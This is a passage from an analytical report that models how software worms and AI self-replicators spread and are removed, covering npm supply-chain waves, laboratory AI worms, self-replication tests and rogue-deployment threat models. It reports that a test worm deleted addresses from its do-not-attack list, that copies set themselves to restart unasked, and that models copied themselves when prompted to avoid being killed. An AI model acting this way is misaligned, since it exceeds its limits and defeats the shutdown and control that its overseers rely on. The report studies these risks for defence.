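These times are fairly typical. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, ten of them on npm. The median release was online for 3.1 hours, and the longest known time was two and a half days.

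Most of the delay at AsyncAPI was in detection. An outside researcher warned the project after six hours, and npm deleted the packages less than two hours later. An npm rule delayed removal at Postman. Owners can't withdraw a package that other public packages need, so Postman had to ask npm's staff to remove the last four. The rule is meant to stop one owner from breaking other people's software, but it delays the removal of the packages that can reach the most machines.

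Withdrawing a package from npm does not delete copies stored elsewhere. The Trigger.dev engineer's machine was infected more than four hours after npm had deleted Postman's last infected version. On 1 December, a week after Datadog last saw a newly infected package, Wiz saw over 200 new repositories of stolen data in about 12 hours. Some machines were probably installing stored copies. Companies can also reinfect themselves. The incident response firm Sygnia has handled cases in which a company used its own infected packages internally, so restoring a cleaned system could bring the worm back, according to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026).

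Stolen keys last much longer than infected packages, because each owner has to notice the theft and replace the key. Postman revoked its key after three and a half hours. But about a week after the outbreak, Wiz found that more than 60 percent of the leaked npm keys still worked. If keys are revoked at a constant rate, their average life is about two weeks, a hundred times the median life of a malicious release.

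Microsoft found that a later variant of the malware, from August 2026, could install a program that watched a stolen GitHub key and destroyed files if the key stopped working, as it would if the owner revoked it. Antipov (2026), in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*, reports a similar mechanism in an infected package from the company Tensorlake that October. Owners who delay revoking a key for fear of losing files give the attackers more time. Microsoft advises owners to replace keys from a clean machine.

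### Did old keys start new waves?

A leftover publishing key doesn't contain the worm, as an infected USB stick in a drawer does, but it can still be a source of seeding. The worm uses a key within minutes of finding it. If the key still works after npm has blocked the worm, a person can use it months later to plant a new version. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers could hoard keys for this purpose. The November data was also public, so people other than the original attackers could have copied the keys.

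Many new waves appeared in 2026. Santos-Grueiro's census of attacks on established npm packages from April 2023 to September 2026 contains 17 waves, though not all of them were worms. By October 2026, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described the pattern as ordinary.

There is less evidence on how these waves began, but the good evidence points to new thefts rather than old leaks. Aikido, a security company, traced the theft of AsyncAPI's keys to 22 November 2025, less than two days before the first infected packages appeared. The attackers had proposed a change to AsyncAPI's code, and an automated check of that proposal exposed the keys. AsyncAPI had at first suspected an old leak because its npm key was three years old.

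In July 2026 attackers broke into AsyncAPI again by a similar method (Microsoft, 2026). This was also a new theft. Endor Labs found that the malware's ability to spread was switched off, so the attack was not really a new wave of the worm.

ChainDrop, the August 2026 variant, is the most likely to have reused credentials stolen in an earlier wave. Microsoft thinks it began with a package maintainer's stolen credentials, and *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) describes a compromised GitHub account. Neither source dates the theft, so it could have happened during an earlier wave or the day before the attack.

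Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that a known version of the worm reappeared in four releases in September 2026, after 111 days. This shows that somebody had kept the malware, but it is not evidence that they had kept any keys. Key reuse remains plausible for several waves, but no published investigation has demonstrated it for any of them.

### What the new registry rules changed

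After the first wave, GitHub announced that it would phase out npm's older, long-lived keys and make new publishing keys expire within seven days. Aikido notes that the November wave came just before the deadline for revoking the old keys. The attackers may have wanted to use them while they still worked.

Short-lived keys reduce the stock available for later seeding. They do much less against the worm itself, which needed 15 minutes at Postman.

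GitHub also encouraged trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from one approved build process, so there is no stored publishing key to steal from a developer's laptop. But an attacker who controls the build process can still publish. Of 4,229 malicious versions, Santos-Grueiro found that 119, from 46 packages, had gone through the projects' own trusted publishers. AsyncAPI was moving to trusted publishing when the November attack happened, and the infected packages of July 2026 were published through its approved process with valid signatures.

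Other changes reduce the number of machines that each package infects. In June 2026, GitHub announced that version 12 of npm's installation program would no longer run set-up scripts without the user's approval. In July, GitHub's automatic update service began waiting three days before proposing a new version of a package, except for security fixes.

ChainDrop nevertheless spread in August, mostly through set-up scripts, so many machines must still have been running them. Microsoft counted more than 400 infected packages and Aikido more than 1,300, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives an install figure more than 20 times that of the November packages. That figure includes installs of clean versions, and nobody has published the number of machines ChainDrop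 infected. The outbreak shows that the rules had not stopped transmission by August, but not how much they had reduced it.

ChainDrop could also spread through GitHub repositories, which npm does not control. It could add files to a victim's repositories that started the malware again when a developer opened the project in certain coding tools. This makes repositories another class of host, so the worm no longer alternates strictly between packages and machines.

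Waiting before installing new versions looks more promising. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of Santos-Grueiro's 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day delay 40. How far this lowers R depends on how many people wait. Suppose R0 is 2, so that each infected package leads to four more. To bring that below one, the delay must prevent more than three quarters of infections. Since a one-day delay blocks 88 percent of malicious releases, about 85 percent of machines must use it. This assumes that releases would still be withdrawn as quickly if hardly anyone installed them on the first day, which depends on scanners finding the malware before it has victims. GitHub scans every new version on npm, but a person has to confirm each detection before the package is removed.

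## AI-driven worms in laboratory networks

The worms described so far could break into machines only by methods programmed into them. Mirai, for example, needed a new version before it could infect routers with strong passwords. A worm guided by a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could instead examine each machine and work out how to break in. In 2026 two research groups tested such worms on machines they had set up as targets.

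The worms in both experiments used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no company could stop the copies by cutting off access to the model. Here, an "AI replicator" is an AI system that sets up working copies of itself on other machines, and those copies can do the same.

### A week on a network of 33 machines

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* in June 2026. They built an isolated imitation of a company network from 33 virtual machines: 25 Linux servers and workstations, four Windows machines, and four that imitated small devices such as a printer and a camera. They designated five of the Linux machines as having a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. They gave every machine at least one weakness, such as outdated software or a reused password.

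In each of 15 runs, the researchers released one copy of the worm and let it spread for seven days. On average it gained full control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies in each run averaged 5.1 generations.

The worm could edit its own program, so the researchers did not rely on its logs alone. They inspected the machines directly and counted only the infections that both sources supported. Several times, the worm removed addresses from a list of machines it was not allowed to attack. The barriers around the network ran outside the machines it could reach, and it did not get past them.

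The worm took about five days to reach half the network, because the model had to run hundreds of times for each target. The number of infected machines rose in a nearly straight line at first and then slowed. A worm with plenty of susceptible hosts should spread exponentially, since every new copy adds to the rate of infection, but in a network of 33 machines the easy targets soon run out. All the copies in a run also shared computing power that could handle only about ten requests to the model at once, so extra copies may have had to wait. For both reasons, the curve doesn't reliably show how fast the worm would spread in a larger network.

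### Where the attempts failed

Guan and colleagues followed 954 attempts to infect a machine:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started an attack | 954 | |
| Identified the right weakness | 785 | 82% |
| Gained full control | 346 | 44% |
| Started a working copy | 306 | 88% |

Just under a third of the attempts produced a copy. Most failures happened during the break-in, usually because the model chose a suitable attack but made mistakes carrying it out. A failed attempt did little more than delay the worm, because other copies could try the same machine again. Copying worked well partly because the researchers had written tools for it after the model kept making errors.

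The results for individual machines also allow a comparison between types:

| Type of machine | Number | Attempts that gained control | Machines controlled within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, designated as having a GPU | 5 | 52% | 86% |
| Imitation devices | 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Other Linux | 20 | 30% | 67% |
| Windows | 4 | 22% | 52% |

(The counts behind this table add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, slightly different from the totals above. They leave out ten runs in which a set-up error made one GPU machine impossible to break into.)

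These differences may have more to do with the planted weaknesses than with the types of machine. The worm gained control of two of the other Linux machines in all 15 runs, but of another two in only one run each. A different choice of weaknesses could have reversed the order. Windows may also have been harder for a more general reason. Guan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to manage Windows mostly from instructions for using a mouse and menus, whereas the worm had to type commands.

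The worm succeeded about as often against documented flaws in particular software (43 percent of attempts) as against general mistakes such as weak passwords (48 percent). Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The researchers added public information about these flaws to a library that the worm could search, and the worm gained control of the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. Hajime's operator had to release an update to that worm to make MikroTik routers susceptible, whereas a new library entry could be enough to enlarge the population susceptible to an AI-driven worm.

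### GPU hosts and dependent hosts

The Toronto worm's model needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than a camera or an office PC has, so the design has two classes of host. A GPU host runs both the model and the program that carries out attacks. A dependent host runs only the program, which sends its queries to a model on another machine.

Hosts of either class can infect hosts of both classes, so all four entries of K can be above zero. But a dependent host can infect others only while some GPU host responds to its queries. If it loses contact with all GPU hosts, it becomes a dead-end host. Infected Mirai devices similarly relied on their operator's loader, but this worm is designed to acquire more GPU hosts as it spreads. If one GPU host goes offline, the dependent hosts switch to another, so defenders would have to find or cut off every GPU host.

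Dependent hosts also have to share the model's time. Each GPU in the experiment could handle about three to six requests at once. If one GPU host can keep six dependent hosts working at full speed, then twelve would each work at half speed and infect about half as many machines before being removed. The entries of K then fall as the share of dependent hosts grows, even if susceptible machines remain plentiful. Standard models leave this effect out because an ordinary worm needs hardly any computing power.

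The 15 main runs did not test this arrangement. The researchers had 30 GPUs, but equipping the five designated machines in each of the 15 simultaneous runs would have taken 75. Instead, they put their GPUs in a shared pool outside the imitation networks, and every copy of the worm used it. The designated machines received the worm but no model of their own. In effect, every infected machine was a dependent host, and disconnecting the pool would have stopped all 15 outbreaks. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting with a single GPU might spread more slowly.

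A separate test covered copying to a GPU host, with real GPUs attached to the five machines. The worm began with full control of its target, so this test measured only the copying. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 percent), the worm installed the model and started a new copy that used it. Ordinary copying, without the model, succeeded in 30 of the 32. With so few attempts, the true success rate for copying with the model could plausibly be from about 50 to 80 percent.

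The Toronto results therefore cover the two halves of the process separately. They do not show a worm breaking into a GPU host, installing its model there and using that model to break into the next machine.

### Copying the model at every step

Researchers at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had tested that whole sequence a month earlier. In previous tests, models already had access to the target machine or attempted the steps separately, as in RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) required a model to break into a server and set up a working copy there.

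Each run had one attacking machine and one target with a single, easy weakness. The researchers told the model where the target was and what to do. They counted a run as a success if the copied model answered a request. Every target had enough GPU capacity to run the model, so this experiment had no dependent hosts.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
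| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% |

The Qwen models are open-weight. The first number after the hyphen in each name gives the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Newer models did much better than older ones. Claude Opus rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model beat an older one more than four times its size.

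The Qwen results measure how often a model could copy itself, while the Claude and GPT results measure how often those models could install the largest Qwen model. Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because Anthropic and OpenAI keep them on their own servers. In epidemiological terms, Claude Opus 4.6 was seeding another model's outbreak, so its 81 percent success rate does not show how well the resulting Qwen copies would spread. Qwen models succeeded in 19 percent of their own runs.

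The table also leaves out refusals. The largest Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times, so only 7 percent of all its runs produced a copy. A copy that refuses to attack spreads no further, like a dead-end host, so refusals could slow a real outbreak considerably. Air and colleagues doubt that defenders could count on this, because the refusals were inconsistent and anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it not to refuse.

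### Do copies of copies still work?

To test further generations, the researchers saved a machine that the largest Qwen model had infected and used it to attack a new target. They then repeated this with a machine infected at the second hop.

| Hop | Runs without a refusal | Broke in | Working copies | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 30 | 9 | 19% |
| 2 | 114 | 107 | 10 | 9% |
| 3 | 94 | 90 | 6 | 6% |

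The weaknesses differed from hop to hop, so the fall from 19 to 6 percent does not by itself show that copies get worse with each generation. Later copies broke in more often, in about 95 percent of runs compared with 64 percent at the first hop, but fewer of their break-ins led to a working copy. The share was 30 percent at the first hop, 9 percent at the second and 7 percent at the third.

Each copy set up its software in its own way, which may have made the next copy harder to set up. Using the same target at every hop would have helped separate this effect from differences between targets. If refusals count as failures, the success rates are 7, 9 and 1 percent, and the decline between the first two hops disappears.

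The Toronto worm usually failed to break in but copied itself easily once it had, while the largest Qwen model usually broke in but failed to set up a copy. The Toronto worm had purpose-built tools for copying and did not have to move a model in the main runs. The Qwen model had to transfer about 119 gigabytes and get everything running with general-purpose software.

Air and colleagues also tested a chain of infections across rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model started on the Canadian server and infected the other three in turn, using a different weakness each time. It received one set of instructions at the start and no human help after that. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

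This shows that an AI replicator can pass through several generations, but not that it usually does. If each hop succeeded a third of the time, as in the model's earlier runs, and failed copies could not try again, only one chain in 27 would complete three hops. Each server also had only one target, so the chain could not show how many machines a copy would infect if it had more.

### What the tests left out

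Every target in both experiments was vulnerable. The Toronto worm needed about three attempts for each new copy. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and the worm spent as long on the secure machines as on the others, it would need about 31 attempts. Air and colleagues gave the model its target's address. They think finding vulnerable servers with GPUs would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Their targets also stored login details where real web applications seldom keep them.

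The Toronto network was flat, meaning that every machine could reach every other. Companies often divide their networks so that, for example, an infected printer can't connect to the accounts department's server. Guan and colleagues call their network a worst case and expect even basic divisions to limit the worm substantially. Each part of a divided network would need its own classes in K, like the separate sites that Stuxnet infected.

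Nobody defended the machines in either experiment. The Toronto network had no antivirus software or active firewalls, and Palisade's targets had no system for detecting intruders. Infections could last until the end of the run, so neither experiment measured a removal rate. Leaving out removal for a week may be partly realistic, since Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. But many intruders try to stay hidden and the Toronto worm did not, so a company might well notice it sooner.

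In one run in Toronto, the researchers accidentally left a file of administrator passwords in the worm's program. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every copy except one, which they had missed. That copy still had the passwords and infected much of the network again. The researchers left this run out of their results because a real worm would not start with the passwords. But, as with Mirai, a network can be infected again whenever defenders stop the copies without changing the passwords or fixing the flaws.

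In two runs, copies also set their machine to restart them if they stopped, although nobody had instructed them to. A defender who only ended the program would therefore have shortened the infection very little.

### Model size and ordinary defences

Outside experts questioned whether a worm could carry a language model around a real network unnoticed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins said the largest models currently need too much computing power to copy themselves this way. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called Palisade's system "a worm with a planner attached". Moving hundreds of gigabytes would also create traffic that a company monitoring its network could spot.

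Air and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that companies running AI models routinely move files of this size, and that defenders could not look for a single pattern because the copies used several transfer methods. Their most successful Qwen model was also one of the smallest. It ran on a single data-centre GPU that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, and they think it could run on consumer hardware. These arguments are strongest for companies that already work with AI, because a transfer of tens of gigabytes to an unfamiliar machine would stand out much more in an ordinary office.

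Model size limits the Toronto design less, because a dependent host never receives the model. But the worm still needs suitable GPUs, and it is unclear how often it would find them. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped in four years, most of them with enough memory. Air and colleagues say that only a small share of the servers reachable from the internet have such a GPU. Both can be true, since data centres may keep thousands of GPUs behind the same defences.

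Other critics thought ordinary security would stop the Toronto worm. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that the test was "at best a lab-based proof of concept" and that basic monitoring could flag the worm's behaviour. Trevor Horwitz, a security chief quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, pointed out that real company networks are much messier than a laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly finds the experiment stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden, and notes that patching, dividing networks and revoking passwords would still block its routes.

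The Toronto team largely agree about the prototype. They deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and they list several signs that defenders could look for. But they warn that a future worm could use the same reasoning to avoid detection, and that faster hardware would leave less time to respond. Neither claim has been tested yet, because no defender was watching for the worm and it was not built to hide.

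Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, was more alarmed. He told Live Science that patching could not stop such a worm, because it would find another hole. He is right about any single patch. One patch applied everywhere could have stopped WannaCry, but it would protect only some of the Toronto machines. Patching many weaknesses could still stop the worm, because every machine left without a usable weakness lowers R.

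### Newer experiments

Nobody seems to have published a replication of either experiment by early December 2026, but WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes related tests by Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai. Of 32 models, 11 copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". The Palisade models were told to make copies, whereas these models had to arrive at copying as a way to survive. The prompts still steered them toward it, so the result does not show how often a model would copy itself during ordinary work.

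In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined whether an AI replicator needs powerful GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they found that a 9-billion-parameter model could get an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns*, the experiments showed that cheap TV boxes can run capable models. If boxes like those that Kimwolf infected could run a good enough model, a replicator on them would no longer depend on GPU hosts, and defenders could not stop it by cutting those hosts off.

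In these tests, small models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in a simplified test. Based on past rates of improvement, Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026, and worms built on them to become possible soon afterwards. They think such a worm might take days to double in number, whereas Mirai at first doubled in little more than an hour.

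## What the measured rates imply for AI replicators

The two laboratory experiments show roughly how fast an AI replicator can spread among undefended machines, but not how soon anyone would remove it. Other studies have measured how long infections last, but only for worms without AI. Together, these results give a rough idea of how quickly defenders would have to act.

### Why only GPU hosts count towards the threshold

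Suppose that each GPU host's model can plan two successful break-ins a day, and that the worm runs on a GPU host for five days before the owner removes it. Each GPU host then causes ten infections. If one machine in twenty has a suitable GPU, those ten include, on average, 0.5 GPU hosts and 9.5 dependent hosts.

Dependent hosts may carry out some of these break-ins, but only with the help of the GPU host's model, so the matrix can credit all ten to the GPU host. The column for dependent hosts then contains only zeros:

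| New infections | From one GPU host | From one dependent host |
|---|---|---|
| GPU hosts | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dependent hosts | 9.5 | 0 |

R0 is the larger diagonal entry, 0.5, so the outbreak dies out. One initial GPU host leads to an average of two GPU hosts, itself included, and 19 dependent hosts. If each GPU host led to 950 dependent hosts instead of 9.5, R0 would still be 0.5. Whether the outbreak grows depends on how many new GPU hosts the worm gains from each one before losing it, regardless of how many other devices it infects.

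Dependent hosts can still help the worm reach GPU hosts. For example, an infected printer might share a network with a company's AI servers. If such infections raised the GPU hosts' share of break-ins from one in twenty to more than one in ten, R0 would rise above 1. Companies could prevent this by keeping their AI servers on a separate network, even if their printers stayed infected.

Even after every GPU host is gone, an operator might be able to reactivate the remaining dependent hosts by connecting a new GPU host, much as someone revived Retadup.

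### Rented GPUs and stolen keys

A replicator that could rent GPU hosts would not have to break into them. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel which implies that an H100, a common data-centre GPU, rents for about $17,000 a year, or $46 a day.

Rented GPUs count as seeds if a human operator pays for them, and the supply ends when the payments do. They belong in K if the replicator earns the money itself. Suppose each GPU host breaks into 0.5 others, as before, and also earns enough to rent another 0.6 for five days each. R0 is then 1.1, so the replicator can sustain itself, provided that earning money does not reduce the number of break-ins. To cover the rent, each GPU host would have to earn about $28 a day. TeamTNT's worm mined at most $2.50 per infected system in total, though a GPU could earn more than an ordinary server.

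Stolen keys for AI services could also replace GPU hosts, because an infected camera with a working key could send its queries to a commercial model. If one in ten machines in the example held such a key, and each key supported as many break-ins as a GPU host, the keys would raise R0 by 1, to 1.5. Guan and colleagues kept their worm from using any keys or cloud computing it found, but they expect a future worm could use both.

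A replicator that relied on API keys would be easier to stop in one respect, because the company that runs the model could refuse its requests or block the account.

### A rough threshold from the Toronto experiment

The Toronto worm took about five days to grow from one machine to half of the network, or 16.5 machines. If the growth had been exponential, its rate would have averaged 0.56 per day (the natural logarithm of 16.5, which is 2.8, divided by five). Nobody was removing copies, so 0.56 is also the number of machines that each copy infected per day. In the one-class model,

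R0 = 0.56 × mean infected lifetime in days

which is below 1 if infections last less than about 1.8 days on average. Owners who cleaned their machines faster than that would have stopped the outbreak.

The figure of 1.8 days is only an illustration, because the early growth was close to a straight line. A worm that gains a steady 3.1 machines a day causes 3.1 infections a day per copy when there is one copy, but only 0.19 per copy when there are 16.5. To stop it, defenders would have to remove each copy within about eight hours at the beginning, but would have more than five days at the end. R0 describes the beginning, so they may have less than 1.8 days.

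The straight line may partly reflect the shared GPUs, which suggests calculating the rate per GPU instead of per copy. The 15 runs shared 30 GPUs, or two per run, so each GPU supported about 1.55 new infections a day. Five of the 33 machines (15 percent) stood in for GPU hosts, and in the separate test the worm installed its model in 69 percent of attempts. If all these rates applied at once, each GPU host would produce 1.55 × 0.15 × 0.69 = 0.16 new GPU hosts a day, so a host would have to last a little over six days to replace itself.

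Both thresholds assume that every machine is vulnerable. If some are not, and the worm spends as long on them as on the others, the infection rate falls in proportion and infections have to last longer:

| Share of machines that are vulnerable | Lifetime needed if all copies spread equally | Lifetime needed for GPU hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 days | 6 days |
| 50% | 3.6 days | 12 days |
| 10% | 18 days | 2 months |
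| 1% | 6 months | 20 months |

In most office networks, probably far fewer than 5 in 33 hosts have a GPU. If only 1 in 100 did, the durations for GPU hosts would be about 15 times as long. Faster hardware would shorten all the durations.

### How long real infections last

These lifetimes come from the malware and key studies:

| Host or key | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Routers with Mirai | 12 hours on average |
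| Home devices with Mozi | 49 hours on average |
| PCs with Conficker | less than 111 weeks on average |
| Malicious releases of packages | 3.1 hours (median) |
| Leaked npm publishing keys | about two weeks on average |
| Keys exposed on websites | public for 12 months on average when found |

Mirai's 12 hours are well below the 1.8-day threshold, and Mozi's 49 hours are slightly above it. But both kinds of device would be dependent hosts, so removing them would barely affect R0.

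The closest figure for how long GPU hosts stay infected is the ten days that companies typically take to detect an intrusion, which Air and colleagues cite. If GPU hosts stayed infected that long on average, the worm would need about 60 percent of machines to be vulnerable to keep spreading, even on a network with as many GPUs as Toronto's. With one GPU host per hundred machines, it would die out even if every machine were vulnerable. The calculation doesn't account for a worm that looks specifically for GPU servers, which might spread even under these conditions.

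Keys last longer than most of the lifetimes in the threshold table. A replicator that ran on stolen model access would therefore depend less on owners' habits and more on how quickly AI companies noticed misuse.

The figure for packages means little without an infection rate, because one popular package can infect thousands of machines within hours. The Toronto threshold would not apply to an AI replicator that spreads through packages.

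It also would not apply to the small models that Zhou and Freeman expect to run on smart ovens and TV boxes, since every infected device could act as its own GPU host. They estimate a doubling time of days. If that meant three days without any removals, each device would infect 0.23 others a day and would have to stay infected for more than 4.3 days on average for the replicator to keep spreading. Mirai and Mozi infections are shorter than that on average. Kimwolf survives a reboot and probably lasts much longer, so a slow replicator may spread more easily among TV boxes than among routers.

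### A model with a critical population size

So far, each copy has spread equally well whether it was alone or one of thousands. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) ask what happens if AI agents cooperate.

They begin with agents that work alone. In each interval of time, an agent tries to add new agents by breaking into a computer, using a stolen key or recruiting an agent that is already running. The attempt succeeds with probability q and then adds κ agents on average, while a fraction μ of the population is lost. The population changes by

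N × (κ × q − μ)

per interval, where N is its size. It grows if q is greater than μ/κ. This is the usual threshold in another form, since each agent adds κ × q/μ others before it is lost, and that number is R.

When the agents cooperate, they all work on one shared attempt. Its probability of success, p(N), rises with the size of the group, and a success adds κ agents for each existing one. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra level of depth solves the same share of the remaining cases but costs several times as much work. If a larger group can divide up the work, then

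p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a group of known size N_ref, and β measures how much the agents gain from cooperating. Each doubling of the group's size cuts its chance of failure by the same percentage.

In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time but would need 20 percent to replace its losses. With β at 0.035, a doubling cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4 percent, so it takes nearly five doublings to reach 20 percent:

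| Agents | Success rate | R |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 463 | 20% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.4 |

The population shrinks if it has fewer than 463 agents and grows if it has more, even though no agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in groups.

A matrix with constant entries can't produce this result, because its R0 is the same for one infected host as for a thousand. Seeding more hosts therefore cannot lift an outbreak over the threshold. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, by contrast, the population would keep growing after an operator started 500 agents at once and left.

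The model also implies that a safety test on a few agents could miss the danger. OpenAI has published results for teams of up to 16 agents on cybersecurity tasks, but it has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers test gradually larger groups under controlled conditions before deploying them.

The figure of 463 has no empirical basis, because nobody has measured β for the task of adding agents. It is also sensitive to β. Doubling β would lower the critical size to 86, and halving it would raise the critical size to about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka cite a study of a different task, reproducing software, in which success rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. The Toronto run with the leaked passwords shows that sharing discoveries can help, but it doesn't show how much.

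### Constant losses and unlimited resources

Crawley and Tanaka assume that the population loses the same fraction of its members at any size. Conficker's steady decline over several years supports this.

In some outbreaks, defenders could remove many hosts at once, as they did with Retadup and the packages that Shai-Hulud infected. Large or damaging outbreaks attract this response, so the loss rate may jump once a population becomes conspicuous.

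Even a modest jump in the removal rate could stop a population from growing. Suppose that defenders in the example remove agents 50 percent faster once there are more than 1,000. The population would then need a success rate of 30 percent to keep growing, which takes about 21,000 agents. A population that started at 500 would therefore stop growing at about 1,000.

The assumption of unlimited resources fits the record worse, since Hajime and probably Conficker stopped growing when they ran short of vulnerable devices. A replicator that needed large GPUs would run short sooner. If scarcity halved the number of agents that each success added, the critical size in the example would rise from 463 to 1.7 million agents, which might be more than the available GPUs could support.

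Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that both quantities could vary with population size and do not offer the model as a forecast. Despite these objections, a weaker version of their central point still holds. A small test cannot rule out growth at intermediate population sizes, where cooperation already helps and neither scarcity nor defenders have much effect yet.

Hajime grew rapidly after its MikroTik update, which gives some support to another of their assumptions, that one success can benefit many members at once. But the operator supplied the new method, and having more infected devices had not helped to find it.

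### Is malware a fair guide?

An AI replicator can change its methods without an update from its operator, which is the main reason to doubt the comparison. Built-in limits such as Stuxnet's stop date might also fail on a worm that can edit its own program, as the Toronto worm could.

The malware record may also reflect a shortage of good exploits, and AI could end that shortage. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, note that individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, some of which infected tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder. The destructive 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to new worms of this kind is obtaining exploits this good, which work on widely used software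 without any action by the user.

Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts and forecasters on when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such exploits. The experts' median answer was 2031 and the forecasters' was 2029, and Halstead and Righetti now think both look conservative. Their study concerns worms that people build with AI's help, but an AI replicator with the same exploits would have much larger entries in K than the Toronto worm.

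AI systems might also acquire computers without breaking into them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term "rogue replication" for AI systems that can acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues say METR introduced this threat model in 2024. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR judged that models on the existing trend were unlikely to manage this within six months. It argued that agents would have to be much more reliable than they were to evade police and fraud investigators, and that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.

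METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Inside an AI company, suitable GPUs are plentiful, so the removal rate matters more than the supply of hosts.

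AI replicators, however, are large, costly to run and conspicuous. Mozi can last for months on a router partly because it uses little that the owner would miss, whereas a language model occupies a GPU that somebody is paying for and probably wants to use. People who steal computing power for cryptomining face a similar problem, since the victim eventually sees the bill. The Toronto worm also spread far more slowly than Code-Red or Mirai.

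Measured malware rates are probably a better guide to how quickly AI replicators would be removed than to how quickly they would infect devices. Infection speed depends on a worm's own abilities, which AI could change quickly, but removal depends largely on owners, manufacturers and internet providers, who would be the same whether or not the worm used AI. The main uncertainty is whether they would notice a busy GPU sooner than they notice an infected router.

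In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore quotes Palisade's Jeffrey Ladish warning that soon nobody might be able to shut down a rogue AI. Conficker's long survival shows that malware doesn't need intelligence to outlast attempts to shut it down. An AI replicator might add the ability to find new hosts as the old ones disappear.

Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI escaping human control. If criminals did this, the damage could be large even if R stayed below 1, because they would keep seeding new infections, as Kimwolf's operators did.

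### No known case outside the laboratory

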